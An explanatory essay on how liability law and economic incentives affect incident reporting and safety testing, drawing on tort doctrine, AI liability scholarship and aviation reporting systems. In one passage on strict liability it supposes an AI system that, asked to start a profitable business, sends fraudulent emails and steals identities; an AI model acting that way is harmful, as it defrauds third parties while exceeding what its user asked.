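# How legal liability affects incident reporting and adversarial testing within organisations

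## What legal rules make a safety record risky for the organisation that writes it?

Organisations that run dangerous machinery, treat patients or release software usually try to learn from what goes wrong. Two of their main tools are incident reporting, in which staff write down failures and near-failures, and adversarial testing (also called red teaming), in which people try to make a system fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. Both produce records that can become evidence against the organisation in a lawsuit. Legal liability, meaning responsibility for harm or wrongdoing that courts enforce through damages, fines or criminal penalties, can therefore affect whether anyone makes these records.

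In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) borrow a working definition from safety science, in which an incident is an event that caused harm or could have caused it, and one that caused no harm is a near miss. They compared reporting systems in nine American industries, including nuclear power and healthcare, and found that few achieve both learning and accountability. The two aims require opposite designs because people will not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them for what they disclose.

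This section mostly describes American law, and uses California's rules where states differ. As an invented example, suppose an engineer at a stairlift company visits a customer's house and sees an empty chair run past its upper stop and hit the end of the rail. She finds that the switch that should cut the motor fails when the battery is low. She writes her manager a one-page memo that describes the fault, warns that a rider could be thrown, and says the company should test the rest of the batch. The manager forwards it to the vice-president for products, who does nothing. Eight months later, another chair from the same batch overruns its stop and throws its rider down the stairs. He breaks a hip and sues.

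### What the rider has to prove

The rider can first sue for negligence, which the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 401. Basic Standard of Care* (2025), a model jury instruction, defines as the failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm. The jury must decide how a reasonably careful stairlift maker would have acted. That depends largely on whether the accident was foreseeable, since nobody can guard against a danger that nobody could foresee. The rider can use the memo to show that the company's own engineer anticipated the fault eight months earlier, whereas without it he would need an expert to testify that a competent maker would have anticipated it.

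His second route is strict liability, under which a seller pays for harm from a defective product no matter how careful the seller was. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1200. Strict Liability* (2023) lists three kinds of defect: manufacture, design and warnings. The Council's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) sets out one test for a design defect, which is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would have expected. A chair that throws its rider down the stairs clearly fails this test, and the rider can argue this without knowing that the memo exists.

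Strict liability of this kind covers only products, and American courts have not settled whether software is one. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, reviews the cases in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In 2023, a California court refused to treat social media platforms as products but let the negligence claims go ahead. In 2025, a federal court in Florida treated an AI chatbot as a product. Ramakrishnan argues that even if more courts follow the Florida ruling, product liability can only supplement negligence for AI developers, because it covers only what a company sells or distributes and so would not cover a dangerous model stolen from a developer's servers.

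The rider must prove causation on either route. The requirement is demanding in negligence because he must show that the company's carelessness, and nothing else about the lift, led to his fall. The company may reply that he had unfastened his belt, or that this chair failed for an unrelated reason. The memo helps him rebut much of this because it identifies the switch and recommends the test that would have found the fault in his chair.

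A safety record that makes a company look careless may also help a plaintiff indirectly, even if it doesn't show what caused the harm, because judges tend to require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Ramakrishnan cites a 1962 case in which a ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a crewman who had gone overboard and whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the appeals court still made the defendant pay in full.

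### From knowledge to punishment

Punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, are often the bigger worry for a company. Courts often award them because a defendant knew of a risk and disregarded it. A safety memo is most dangerous in these cases because it is direct evidence of what the company knew and when.

Punitive damages are fairly hard to win in California. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3946. Punitive Damages* (2023), the rider needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct that showed "willful and knowing disregard" for safety, even if nobody wished to hurt anyone. Such disregard means that the defendant was aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. An officer, a director or a "managing agent" must also have committed, authorised or knowingly approved the conduct.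 A managing agent is an employee with enough independent authority that their decisions ultimately determine corporate policy, which may well describe the vice-president but not the engineer.

Who read the memo therefore matters a great deal. Horvitz & Levy, an appellate law firm, describes an employment case in which the appeals court struck out punitive damages because the managing agent who made the final decision to dismiss the plaintiff did not actually know of any malicious conduct by the subordinates who had recommended the dismissal. By the same logic, forwarding the memo to a managing agent may increase the stairlift company's risk of punitive damages more than writing it did.

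A recent trial shows how these rules combine. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard a 20-year-old woman's claim that Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that her lawyers showed the jury internal Meta documents in which Mark Zuckerberg and other executives described efforts to attract children and teenagers and keep them on the platform. The jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent and had acted with malice. It awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026), so the finding of malice doubled the total. The verdict does not show which exhibits persuaded the jurors. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*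 (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the result in June, and 630 KHOW's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that both companies have since appealed.

Safety records can also help the defence. Had the stairlift company tested the batch and replaced the faulty switches, the memo would have supported its best argument. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over the suicide of a teenager who had used ChatGPT, both sides rely on the company's testing. The complaint, in Ramakrishnan's account, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and points to its published results. A record of a danger hurts a company most when there is no record of a response, but the engineer has to decide whether to write before she knows whether the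 company will respond.

### How the rider gets the memo

The rider does not know about the memo when he sues, but he finds it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The federal rules, reproduced in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026), let him ask for anything that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged, even if a court would not admit it as evidence. He can request "all records of chairs overrunning their stops" without knowing any document's title or date, and the company has 30 days to respond. Committee notes in the U.S. Code (2011) cite a survey which found that discovery frequently turns up evidence the parties could not otherwise have obtained. Discovery is narrower in most of Europe, so the company would be less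 likely to have to hand over the same memo there.

Destroying a damaging record can also hurt the company in court. If a company loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, and the judge finds that it meant to deprive the other side of them, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable, or may enter judgment for the other side. These penalties apply only to records that once existed, so a company faces no penalty under the discovery rules for never writing a memo.

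A company that sends a safety memo to its lawyers may try to withhold it under attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications made to get legal advice out of court. The leading case on how the privilege applies to companies is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes it as still the widely accepted standard. Upjohn, a drug maker, had learned that a foreign subsidiary was making questionable payments to officials. Its lawyers sent managers a questionnaire and interviewed staff, and the tax authorities then demanded the answers. A lower court had limited the privilege to people senior enough to direct the company's response to legal advice, fearing that a broader privilege would create a "zone of silence" around corporate affairs. The Supreme Court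 extended it to ordinary employees, reasoning that they often hold the information a lawyer needs.

The Court addressed the worry about silence by distinguishing communications from facts. The tax authorities could not read what employees had told Upjohn's lawyers, but they could question the employees themselves, and had already interviewed about 25 of them. At the stairlift company, the privilege therefore covers what the engineer tells the general counsel in an interview after the accident. It does not cover her memo, because she wrote it to get a lift mended, and copying in a lawyer afterwards would not change that. It also does not excuse her from answering under oath when the rider's lawyer asks what she saw.

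Work-product protection shields material that a party or its representatives prepare in anticipation of a lawsuit. The memo fails this test too, because it was written before anyone had fallen. If the rider threatened to sue and the company's lawyers then commissioned an analysis of the broken switch, that analysis would probably be protected. The rider could still obtain it by showing a substantial need and no other reasonable way to get the equivalent, but the court would withhold the lawyers' opinions and theories. In *Upjohn* the Court repeated an old warning that without such protection, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten." The warning was about lawyers' files, but it applies just as well to engineers' files.

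A lawyer can extend both protections to outside experts by hiring them to help with the legal work. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains how this works in investigations of cyberattacks. To decide whether the protections apply, judges look at who hired, supervised and paid the experts, and whether their work served a legal or a business purpose. A company that wants to know why its switches fail therefore has a reason to have its law firm commission the investigation.

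The crime-fraud exception removes attorney-client privilege when a client used legal advice to further a crime, a fraud or, in some courts, similar misconduct. If the stairlift company asked its lawyers to help word a letter falsely assuring a safety regulator that no chair had ever overrun its stop, the rider could ask the court to order disclosure of that correspondence. The exception would not apply if the company asked the same lawyers for an honest view of its legal position after the accident. It can be hard to tell whether the exception applies, as judges have found in disputes over Meta's internal research on young users.

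### Why not knowing is an incomplete defence

If the engineer had kept quiet, the company would have a cleaner file but could still be liable, because courts also ask what it should have known. A reasonably careful maker of battery-powered chairs would surely test one with a low battery, and failing to do so can itself be negligent. The rule for warnings is stricter. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), a manufacturer must warn of risks that were "known or knowable" in light of generally accepted scientific knowledge at the time. Whatever the manufacturer actually knew, courts hold it to the knowledge and skill of an expert in the field and presume that it has kept up with every scientific advance.

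A company still has a legal advantage if it did not know of a danger, because punitive damages are much harder to win against it and an injured person loses their best evidence of causation. The "knowable" test also works best for familiar hazards. A competent engineer can look up how switches behave at low voltage. With a new drug or a new AI model, there may be no accepted knowledge to consult, and the company's own testers may be the only people in a position to produce any. The next section uses economic theory to examine when a company profits from leaving such questions alone.

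Scholars disagree about how far courts would let an AI developer plead that a harm was unforeseeable. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues that negligence law can do little about behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, since no court can name the precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that releasing a product despite a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce can itself be careless, and that a developer that told a jury it had done so would be inviting punitive damages. He searched for cases in which a developer had tried this defence against a claim about its model's dangerous behaviour and found none. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions. This is some evidence for his view, though the cases are few and most are at an early stage.

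### The engineer's risks and the company's

The engineer is at risk as well as the company. If she had approved the faulty switch herself two years before, her memo would be close to a confession. Her employer may discipline or dismiss her, a licensing board may take away her right to practise, and in a serious enough case a prosecutor may charge her. The company faces damages and fines, which can be very large. Good Morning America reports that, the day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for breaking state consumer protection law.

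The legal risks to employees and employers partly overlap. A plaintiff can sue both together, and the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3947. Punitive Damages* gives jurors a separate test for each. A company's file on one employee can also hurt the company. Under California's *Civil Code section 3294*, an employer may owe punitive damages for an employee's acts if it knew in advance that the employee was unfit and consciously disregarded the safety of others by employing that person. A run of near-miss reports about the same technician could be evidence of that knowledge and disregard.

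But the remedies differ. A promise not to punish staff who report their own mistakes may persuade the engineer to write, but it doesn't stop the rider's lawyer from reading what she wrote. A reporting privilege, which keeps safety reports from being used as evidence whether or not a lawyer was involved, would protect the company in court, but her manager could still sack her. It would also prevent the rider from using his best evidence.

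Liability can affect three decisions in this story. The engineer decided to report what she saw. Her manager decided to tell the vice-president, and could have told the other customers. Someone had to decide whether to test the rest of the batch, knowing that the results would go into the same files.

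## When does it pay an organisation not to look for risks?

The stairlift company in the previous section had to decide whether to test the rest of the batch. Testing would let it repair the faulty chairs before anyone fell, but would also create records that a rider's lawyer could later obtain. Economists and law professors have modelled choices like this since the early 1990s. They reach different conclusions largely because some assume that looking for a risk doesn't affect what an injured person can prove, while others treat that effect as the main problem.

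### Monitoring employees

American criminal law generally makes a company liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their jobs, even if they disobeyed express instructions. The economic case for this strict rule is that a company that pays for its employees' crimes has a reason to prevent them.

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) argues that holding a company liable for its employees' crimes can discourage it from looking for them. Audits and internal investigations deter some employees from breaking the law, but they also uncover crimes that prosecutors would have missed, and the company is liable for those as well. If the extra penalties exceed the savings from deterrence, the company is better off not looking.

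In a hypothetical company with no monitoring, employees pay ten bribes a year. Each bribe does $1m of harm, and prosecutors discover one in ten. If the fine is $10m for each discovered bribe, the company expects to pay $10m a year, which equals the total harm. The company then hires auditors, and the number of bribes falls to six, but prosecutors now discover half of them by using the auditors' files. The company now expects to pay $30m a year in fines, three times as much as before, even though its auditors prevented four bribes.

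A higher fine strengthens the incentive not to look for risks. If the fine doubled to $20m, the unmonitored company would expect to pay $20m and the monitored one $60m, so monitoring would add $40m to a company's expected fines, up from $20m.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, identified which company measures this problem affects. Some measures, such as tighter financial controls or better pay for managers who obey the law, make a crime harder or less rewarding without changing the odds that the authorities will find out. Strict liability encourages these well enough, since they can only reduce the company's liability. The problem arises with policing, their term for monitoring, investigating and reporting, because it raises the odds of a penalty for every crime that still occurs.

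A company may also struggle to convince its staff that it will investigate. It can announce that it will look into every suspicious payment, but once someone has paid a bribe, an investigation may only add to the company's liability. Employees can work this out, so the announcement deters fewer of them.

Arlen and Kraakman prefer a mixed rule, with a high penalty for companies that fail to police their staff properly and a much lower one for those that do. They object to excusing the second group entirely, because those companies would no longer pay for the harm their business causes and so would do too much of it. The lower penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. In the bribery example, that is $2m for each bribe discovered at the monitored company, against $10m at the unmonitored one. Under this rule, hiring auditors cuts the company's expected penalties from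 $10m to $6m. The $4m saving equals the harm from the four bribes the auditors prevent, so the company will hire auditors whenever they cost less than the harm they prevent.

The discount has to be large to have this effect. *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Arlen, 2012) argued that the discounts in the federal sentencing rules were too small, especially for large companies whose managers had taken part in the crime.

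### Testing products

Arlen and Kraakman wrote mainly about deliberate wrongdoing by staff, but a company that tests a product is usually looking for possible accidents. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied whether liability gives such a company a reason to learn how dangerous its activity is.

His answer was fairly reassuring, as summarised in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014). Under strict liability, companies acquire the socially optimal amount of information, because they pay for all the harm they do and so save money when learning about a risk helps them avoid harm. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, particularly whether courts consider only how much care the company took or also whether it tried to inform itself. Courts would reward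 ignorance if they judged a company only by what it happened to know, rather than holding it to the standard of an informed company.

Shavell and the economist Louis Kaplow argued in another 1992 paper that negligence liability can even lead companies to spend too much on information. A company that meets the legal standard of care escapes liability, so learning how to meet that standard can be worth more to the company than the harm this prevents.

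These models leave out the stairlift company's dilemma. Bajtelsmit and Thistle, who extend Shavell's work, assume that courts work perfectly and can always verify how much care the company took. A claimant would then have no use for the company's test results, because the court would already know everything the results could prove.

People who sue over toxic substances are far from that position. A worker who blames a solvent for his cancer usually has to show that the solvent can cause that kind of cancer (general causation), and then that it caused his own. If nobody has studied the solvent, he is likely to fail at the first step. The company best placed to study it is often the one he wants to sue, and it has little to gain in court from doing so. A study that found no link to cancer would help it defend a case it was already likely to win, while a study that found a link could give every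 exposed worker evidence of general causation.

Ramakrishnan cites two law review articles from 1997 on this problem. Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* examines the perverse incentives that the causation rule creates. Margaret Berger's *Eliminating General Causation* explains why a company can lose by studying its product and publishing what it finds. Under Berger's remedy, the worker would no longer have to prove that the solvent can cause cancer, so the company would gain much less from the lack of studies.

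### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a product that could cause a single accident doing $100m of harm. The company can estimate its expected liability by multiplying together the chance of the accident, the chance that claimants win and the damages they would receive.

If the company does not test, the chance of an accident is 2%. Claimants have little evidence and win 30% of the time. Expected liability is therefore 2% × 30% × $100m, or $0.6m.

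Testing the product and repairing any faults found would cost $0.7m and halve the chance of an accident to 1%. But with the test record as evidence, claimants would win 80% of the time, and the jury would add $50m in punitive damages. Expected liability would be 1% × 80% × $150m, or $1.2m. Adding the cost of the tests and repairs brings the company's expected total to $1.9m, more than three times what it would expect to pay if it did nothing.

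Society would still be better off with the test. The total cost to society is the expected harm plus the cost of preventing it, leaving out lawyers' fees. Damages do not count because they only move money from the company to the injured. Without testing, the total is 2% of $100m, or $2.0m. With testing, it is $1.0m of expected harm plus $0.7m for tests and repairs, or $1.7m. The company saves $1.3m by not testing and leaves society $0.3m worse off.

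The company would refuse to test even if someone else paid for the tests and repairs, because the record doubles its expected liability from $0.6m to $1.2m. Testing would also be the more expensive choice without punitive damages, which may seem harsh to assume against a company that repaired the faults it found. The company's total would fall to $1.5m, still far more than the $0.6m it expects to pay if it doesn't test.

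Even if a reporting privilege completely stopped claimants from using the record, the company would still do better by not testing. Suppose claimants then win 30% of the time whether or not the company has tested. Expected liability after testing falls to 1% × 30% × $100m, or $0.3m, and the total falls to $1.0m, which is still more than the total without testing.

Even complete immunity for companies that test would not change this. The company would still pay $0.7m for tests and repairs, more than the $0.6m it expects to pay if it doesn't test. Protecting the record cannot save the company more than its whole expected liability, which is small because people injured by an untested product so rarely win.

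If courts always rule against a company that did not test, not testing costs 2% × $100m, or $2.0m. Testing then becomes cheaper, even if claimants can use the record.

| Legal rule | Company's cost if it does not test | Company's cost if it tests and repairs | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants can use the record | $0.6m | $1.9m | No |
| Claimants cannot use the record | $0.6m | $1.0m | No |
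| Testing brings complete immunity | $0.6m | $0.7m | No |
| Untested companies always lose, and claimants can use the record | $2.0m | $1.9m | Yes, just |
| Untested companies always lose, and claimants cannot use the record | $2.0m | $1.0m | Yes |

The figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If tests and repairs cost $0.2m, for example, barring claimants from using the record would be enough to make the company test. But the example shows that protecting test records may not lead a company to test unless the law also penalises ignorance.

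The two measures work better together than either does alone. If claimants can use the record, testing pays only when they win more than 95% of cases against untested companies, which is unlikely in most courts. A 50% win rate is enough if they cannot use the record.

Legislators could also raise the damages without changing the odds of losing in court. Ramakrishnan discusses laws that would make a developer pay extra damages when it lost if it had not taken reasonable measures to discover a harmful incident or had not employed independent evaluators. In the example, testing would become the cheaper choice only if an untested company that lost had to pay about $67m on top of compensation, assuming that claimants could not use the tester's record. If they could use it, the extra sum would have to be about $217m. Ramakrishnan thinks such laws are worth considering but doubts that any of them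 could fully offset the incentives that liability creates.

To penalise a company for not knowing about a risk, courts would also have to decide what it should have tested for. Otherwise the company could comply by running a cheap test designed to find nothing. As with the duty to warn, courts would struggle most with new products whose dangers nobody yet understands.

A privilege for test records could also leave injured people better off as a group if it led the company to test, although each of them would lose the best evidence in their case. Without testing, they can expect $2.0m of harm and $0.6m in damages, which leaves $1.4m uncompensated. With testing and the privilege, they could expect $1.0m of harm and $0.3m in damages, which leaves $0.7m uncompensated. If the company would have tested anyway, the privilege would only reduce their expected damages, from $1.2m to $0.3m. The privilege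 is therefore easiest to defend where companies would not otherwise test.

### Would strict liability help with AI?

Scholars of AI liability disagree about how to solve the same problem. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) warned that negligence law could discourage developers from investigating or documenting their models' risks, because the record might help claimants prove negligence. One remedy they listed was replacing negligence with strict liability for certain kinds of risk. Two years later Ramakrishnan, writing alone, concluded that this remedy "may well be worse than the disease."

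Gabriel Weil, by contrast, argues in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that courts in negligence cases examine conduct too narrowly. After a road accident, they consider whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians or whether a lighter car would have been safer for them. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers in much the same way, by checking whether they followed established safety practices. A developer could then meet the legal standard without investigating a danger those practices don't cover.

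Weil argues that under strict liability, the developer would pay for all the harm it caused, so it would keep investing in safety as long as the next precaution saved more than it cost. The developer also knows better than any regulator which precautions would work, and Weil names testing and red-teaming among them. He helped design a Rhode Island bill along these lines. It covers cases in which an AI system does something that would be a legal wrong if a person did it, and neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended or could have foreseen it. The injured person could then recover damages from the developer without identifying a precaution the developer had failed to take.

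Weil's argument works in the example if claimants usually lose because they can't prove carelessness. Under strict liability they don't have to prove it, so if everyone can see that the product caused the accident, they always win, with or without a test record. Not testing then costs the company $2.0m and testing costs it $1.7m, the same as each choice costs society, so the company tests, as Shavell's model predicts.

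Ramakrishnan's first objection is that punitive damages would still be available after the change. A record showing that the developer knew of a danger could still increase the damages it pays, even if the claimant no longer needs that record to win. In the example, $50m in punitive damages would raise the cost of testing from $1.7m to $2.2m, and the company would again prefer not to test. Legislators could abolish punitive damages, but Ramakrishnan considers that a serious drawback because compensation alone can give companies too little reason to take care.

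He also argues that strict liability would still leave developers with a reason to avoid creating the most important evidence, which is evidence of causation. Claimants would still have to prove causation, and that proof would be more valuable to them because they would no longer need to show fault. In his example, a developer releasing a new model can provide access through its own servers, which can log how people use it, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run a copy. Publishing the weights makes misuse more likely, but it also makes it harder for victims of a cyberattack to show which model the attacker used. A developer worried about liability therefore has a reason to choose the more dangerous release. Under negligence, it must weigh this against the risk that a jury will find the choice careless, whereas strict liability provides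 no opposing incentive.

To apply this to the example, suppose claimants lose 70% of their cases against an untested company because they can't show that its product caused the accident. Strict liability doesn't help them, and the company's expected liability stays at $0.6m. If testing raises the claimants' chance of proving causation to 80%, the company's total cost rises to $1.5m, even without punitive damages. A company that tests can fare better under negligence. If it persuades half of all juries that it took reasonable care, claimants win 40% of the time and its total cost falls to $1.1m. The company still avoids testing under both rules, but testing adds $0.9m to its costs under strict liability and $0.5m under negligence.

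The disagreement thus depends largely on whether victims can trace the harm to a particular model. Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI system to start a profitable internet business, and the system sends fraudulent emails and steals people's identities. If the victims can trace the emails to that system, strict liability gives its developer a good reason to look for such behaviour in advance. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank login, where the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Strict liability would give the developer little reason to look for that risk, because it can expect few successful claims whether or not the law requires proof of fault. Ramakrishnan grants that the incentive to avoid evidence is worse under strict liability in one respect and worse under negligence in another.

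The size of the possible harm also matters, since a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose the company in the example has only $40m. Under strict liability, it expects to lose 2% of $40m, or $0.8m, if it does not test. If it tests, it spends $0.7m and expects to lose $0.4m, for a total of $1.1m. It therefore does not test, because bankruptcy would spare it most of the damages. Under a negligence rule that reliably cleared companies that tested and repaired, the company would test, since testing would cost it only $0.7m, less than the $0.8m it would expect to lose otherwise. Ramakrishnan makes this argument about AI accidents that could do trillions of dollars of damage, which no developer could pay for. The advantage depends on juries clearing careful companies, and he acknowledges that negligence law only reduces the problem.

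Neither rule gives a company much reason to look for risks if it underestimates the danger. If the company believed that the chance of an accident was 0.5%, it would expect tests and repairs to prevent only $0.25m of harm and would see no point in spending $0.7m on them. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the developers most eager to release a model will be those that wrongly think it safest. They conclude that regulators should require certain precautions from every company that develops sufficiently powerful models, however small the company thinks the risk is.

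### What pushes a company towards testing

Many companies do test their products, for several reasons that the example leaves out. One is that juries may treat a failure to test as careless. As an industry's leading companies adopt a particular test, those that skip it can expect to lose in court more often because, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, courts generally regard a departure from industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

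A company can also use its diligence as a defence. Ramakrishnan notes that, under a negligence rule, a company's chief lawyer can tell its executives that thorough testing offers some protection in court. The lawyer could not make that argument under strict liability, and decisions about testing might fall to people who worry less about risk. In the example, if claimants won only 20% of cases against a company that had tested and repaired, with no punitive damages, testing would cost the company $0.9m. It would then choose to test if claimants won more than 45% of cases against untested companies. A later section covers how far testing has helped AI developers in court.

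Reputation may matter more than damages. Ramakrishnan quotes a legal scholar's summary of several empirical studies, which found that companies fear the bad publicity from a lawsuit more than the money they might lose. An accident would also drive away customers, whether or not anyone could prove a case against the company, and testing makes an accident less likely. If the company in the example expected to lose more than $130m of business after an accident, it would test even though claimants could use the record. If claimants could not use the record, the threshold would be $40m.

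But publicity can discourage testing too. A leaked report of a dangerous fault can drive customers away even when no accident has happened. Ramakrishnan thinks this market pressure explains much of companies' reluctance to investigate, and that lawsuits add to it. He also notes that regulators can require makers of many other dangerous products to test them or disclose hazards, but he sees no comparable pressure on AI developers.

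The effect of insurance is harder to assess. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention that insurers could charge more to companies that take few precautions, but add that some scholars think insurers have less influence over their customers than people often claim, and that AI risks may be too uncertain to insure. An insurer that pays the claims may also share the company's interest in having no record. In the example, even without punitive damages, the expected payout is $0.8m for a company that has tested and $0.6m for one that has not, so an insurer that set its premiums by expected payouts would charge more to the company that has tested.

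Bajtelsmit and Thistle identify another way insurance can discourage a company from learning about its risks. A company that does not know whether its product is dangerous can buy cover at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates, it may discover that the product is one of the dangerous ones and pay more from then on. A cautious company may be better off with the certainty of the average price, even though in their model the information is free and would help it choose better precautions. They note that this effect is limited in practice because insurers usually renew liability policies every year and can raise the premium of a customer with a bad record.

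Most of these models treat the company as a single decision-maker that maximises profit. In practice, a company usually learns about a danger only if an employee chooses to report it, and the employee has her own job and reputation to protect.

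## Do people report fewer incidents when they fear legal consequences?

Aviation has some of the best evidence on this question because regulators have changed the legal protection for people who report incidents and then counted the reports. Within four years, Denmark weakened that protection and then greatly strengthened it.

### Denmark and the Netherlands

In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced the civil aviation authority to release the contents of the safety reports it had received. Airlines complained, and the country's accident investigators stopped sending the authority supplementary information. By 1998 the authority was receiving half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (2007) by Christensen, who was the authority's director of quality and analysis.

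Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. The Danish paper *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) describes three new rules: reporting became compulsory, the authority could no longer lawfully disclose reports, and prosecutors could not charge people on the basis of reports they had filed.

Over the next two years, the number of flight reports rose by more than 75%. The authority received 3,617 reports in total in 2002. About 2,500 concerned flight operations and nearly 900 concerned air traffic control, including many occurrences of a type that nobody had reported before. Reporting stayed high, averaging about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007, according to Christensen.

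These figures cannot show how much the immunity from prosecution mattered, because all three rules changed at once. Some pilots may have reported only because reporting had become mandatory, and others may have feared press coverage more than prosecution. The earlier fall is a little more informative because only confidentiality had changed, which suggests that the risk of exposure alone can deter people from reporting. But it is hard to say whether people feared prosecutors, employers or claimants' lawyers, since a published report can reach all of them.

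Denmark's paper does not give the baseline year for the 75% rise, so the increase may also be less impressive than it looks. If the authority received 100 flight reports in 1996 and 50 in 1998, a 75% rise from the 1998 figure would bring the total to only 88. The new law may therefore have done little more than reverse the damage done in 1997, at least for flight reports.

In 2000, Dutch authorities prosecuted three air traffic controllers over a 1998 runway incursion (an aircraft or vehicle being on a runway when it should not be) at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The Dutch air traffic control agency said that incident reports from controllers then halved. Flight International, a trade magazine, repeated the claim in an editorial that called for changes in the law, but gave no underlying numbers. The editorial also quoted an official at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation,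 who had seen no such fall across Europe. This slightly strengthens the case that the prosecution caused the Dutch fall, because it makes a general European trend a less likely explanation.

Houtman's 2009 master's thesis, *What is the Relationship between the Increased Use of the Penal Code*, examined Dutch attitudes through 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires. Participants included pilots, controllers, police officers, prosecutors and judges. Houtman concluded that tougher use of the criminal law had made people in some fields less willing to report incidents.

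Houtman's evidence is mostly about what people said, and stated willingness to report can differ from actual reporting. Prosecutions were also not the only change, because European rules had made voluntary reporting compulsory. Houtman was not a neutral observer either. He had spent about 20 years in the Dutch aviation police, had grown uncomfortable with how it held captains responsible, and had then gone to work for the air traffic control agency.

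In his thesis, Houtman found that many pilots and controllers speak freely to investigators without taking legal advice, and become guarded only later. He asked a 28-year-old pilot to imagine that another aircraft had hit hers from the side as she came in to land, killing the people in it. She said she would tell the police honestly that she had not seen it, and was appalled when he explained that this answer might lead to her arrest for involuntary manslaughter. A harsh law may therefore have little effect on reporting until a prosecution makes people aware of it. Houtman recommends teaching staff about their legal position, which would protect them but might also make some of them less willing to report.

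### How the American system protects a pilot

The United States has run a protected reporting system since 1976. It followed a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS* recounts that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided hitting the same mountain six weeks earlier. The crew reported the mistake to the airline, which warned its other pilots, but the industry had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

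The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme within months. It promised anonymity and a limited waiver of disciplinary action, but received few reports because pilots and controllers did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980).

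This comparison is unusually useful because the FAA had offered immunity under both schemes, and the main difference was whether the FAA or NASA received the reports. It suggests that a legal promise does little to encourage reporting if people distrust the body that makes it. However, NASA's scheme also had the support of the main pilots' and controllers' organisations, which agreed to recommend it to their members although most of them had opposed the FAA's version.

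Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and flies 500 feet below her assigned altitude. She reports it to NASA on a form that asks what happened and why, and writes her name and contact details on a strip at the top. A lawyer with aviation experience reads the report at NASA. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department with her name attached. If it describes an accident, which aviation law defines as an event that caused serious injury or substantial damage, NASA sends it to the accident investigators, also with her name attached. NASA does not check whether she broke any other aviation rule.

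An expert analyst then reads the report and may phone her for details. Afterwards the analyst deletes anything that could identify her, her airline or her aircraft, and posts back the date-stamped strip, which is now her only proof that she filed a report. Her account goes into a database, and NASA warns the airport or the FAA if the report reveals an urgent danger.

A pilot who reports an altitude error to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) gets two kinds of legal protection, which Reynard, who was the director of ASRS, distinguishes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. Use immunity prevents the FAA from using her report, or anything derived from it, to discipline her. Transactional immunity protects her from punishment for the error itself, even if the FAA learned of it another way, such as from a controller who saw it on radar.

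This second protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly. The FAA must also not have found her in violation of its rules during the previous five years, and she must prove that she sent her report within ten days. Even if she meets every condition, the FAA can still record that she broke a rule, which would disqualify her from the protection if she broke another within five years.

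Reynard thought a reporting system might conceivably succeed without transactional immunity, but that use immunity was essential. There is some evidence for the first point. The pilots' association AOPA says about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, so the people who filed them had no penalty to escape. However, some of those people may have been unsure whether they had broken a rule and filed to be safe, and immunity may still matter a great deal for the rest of the reports.

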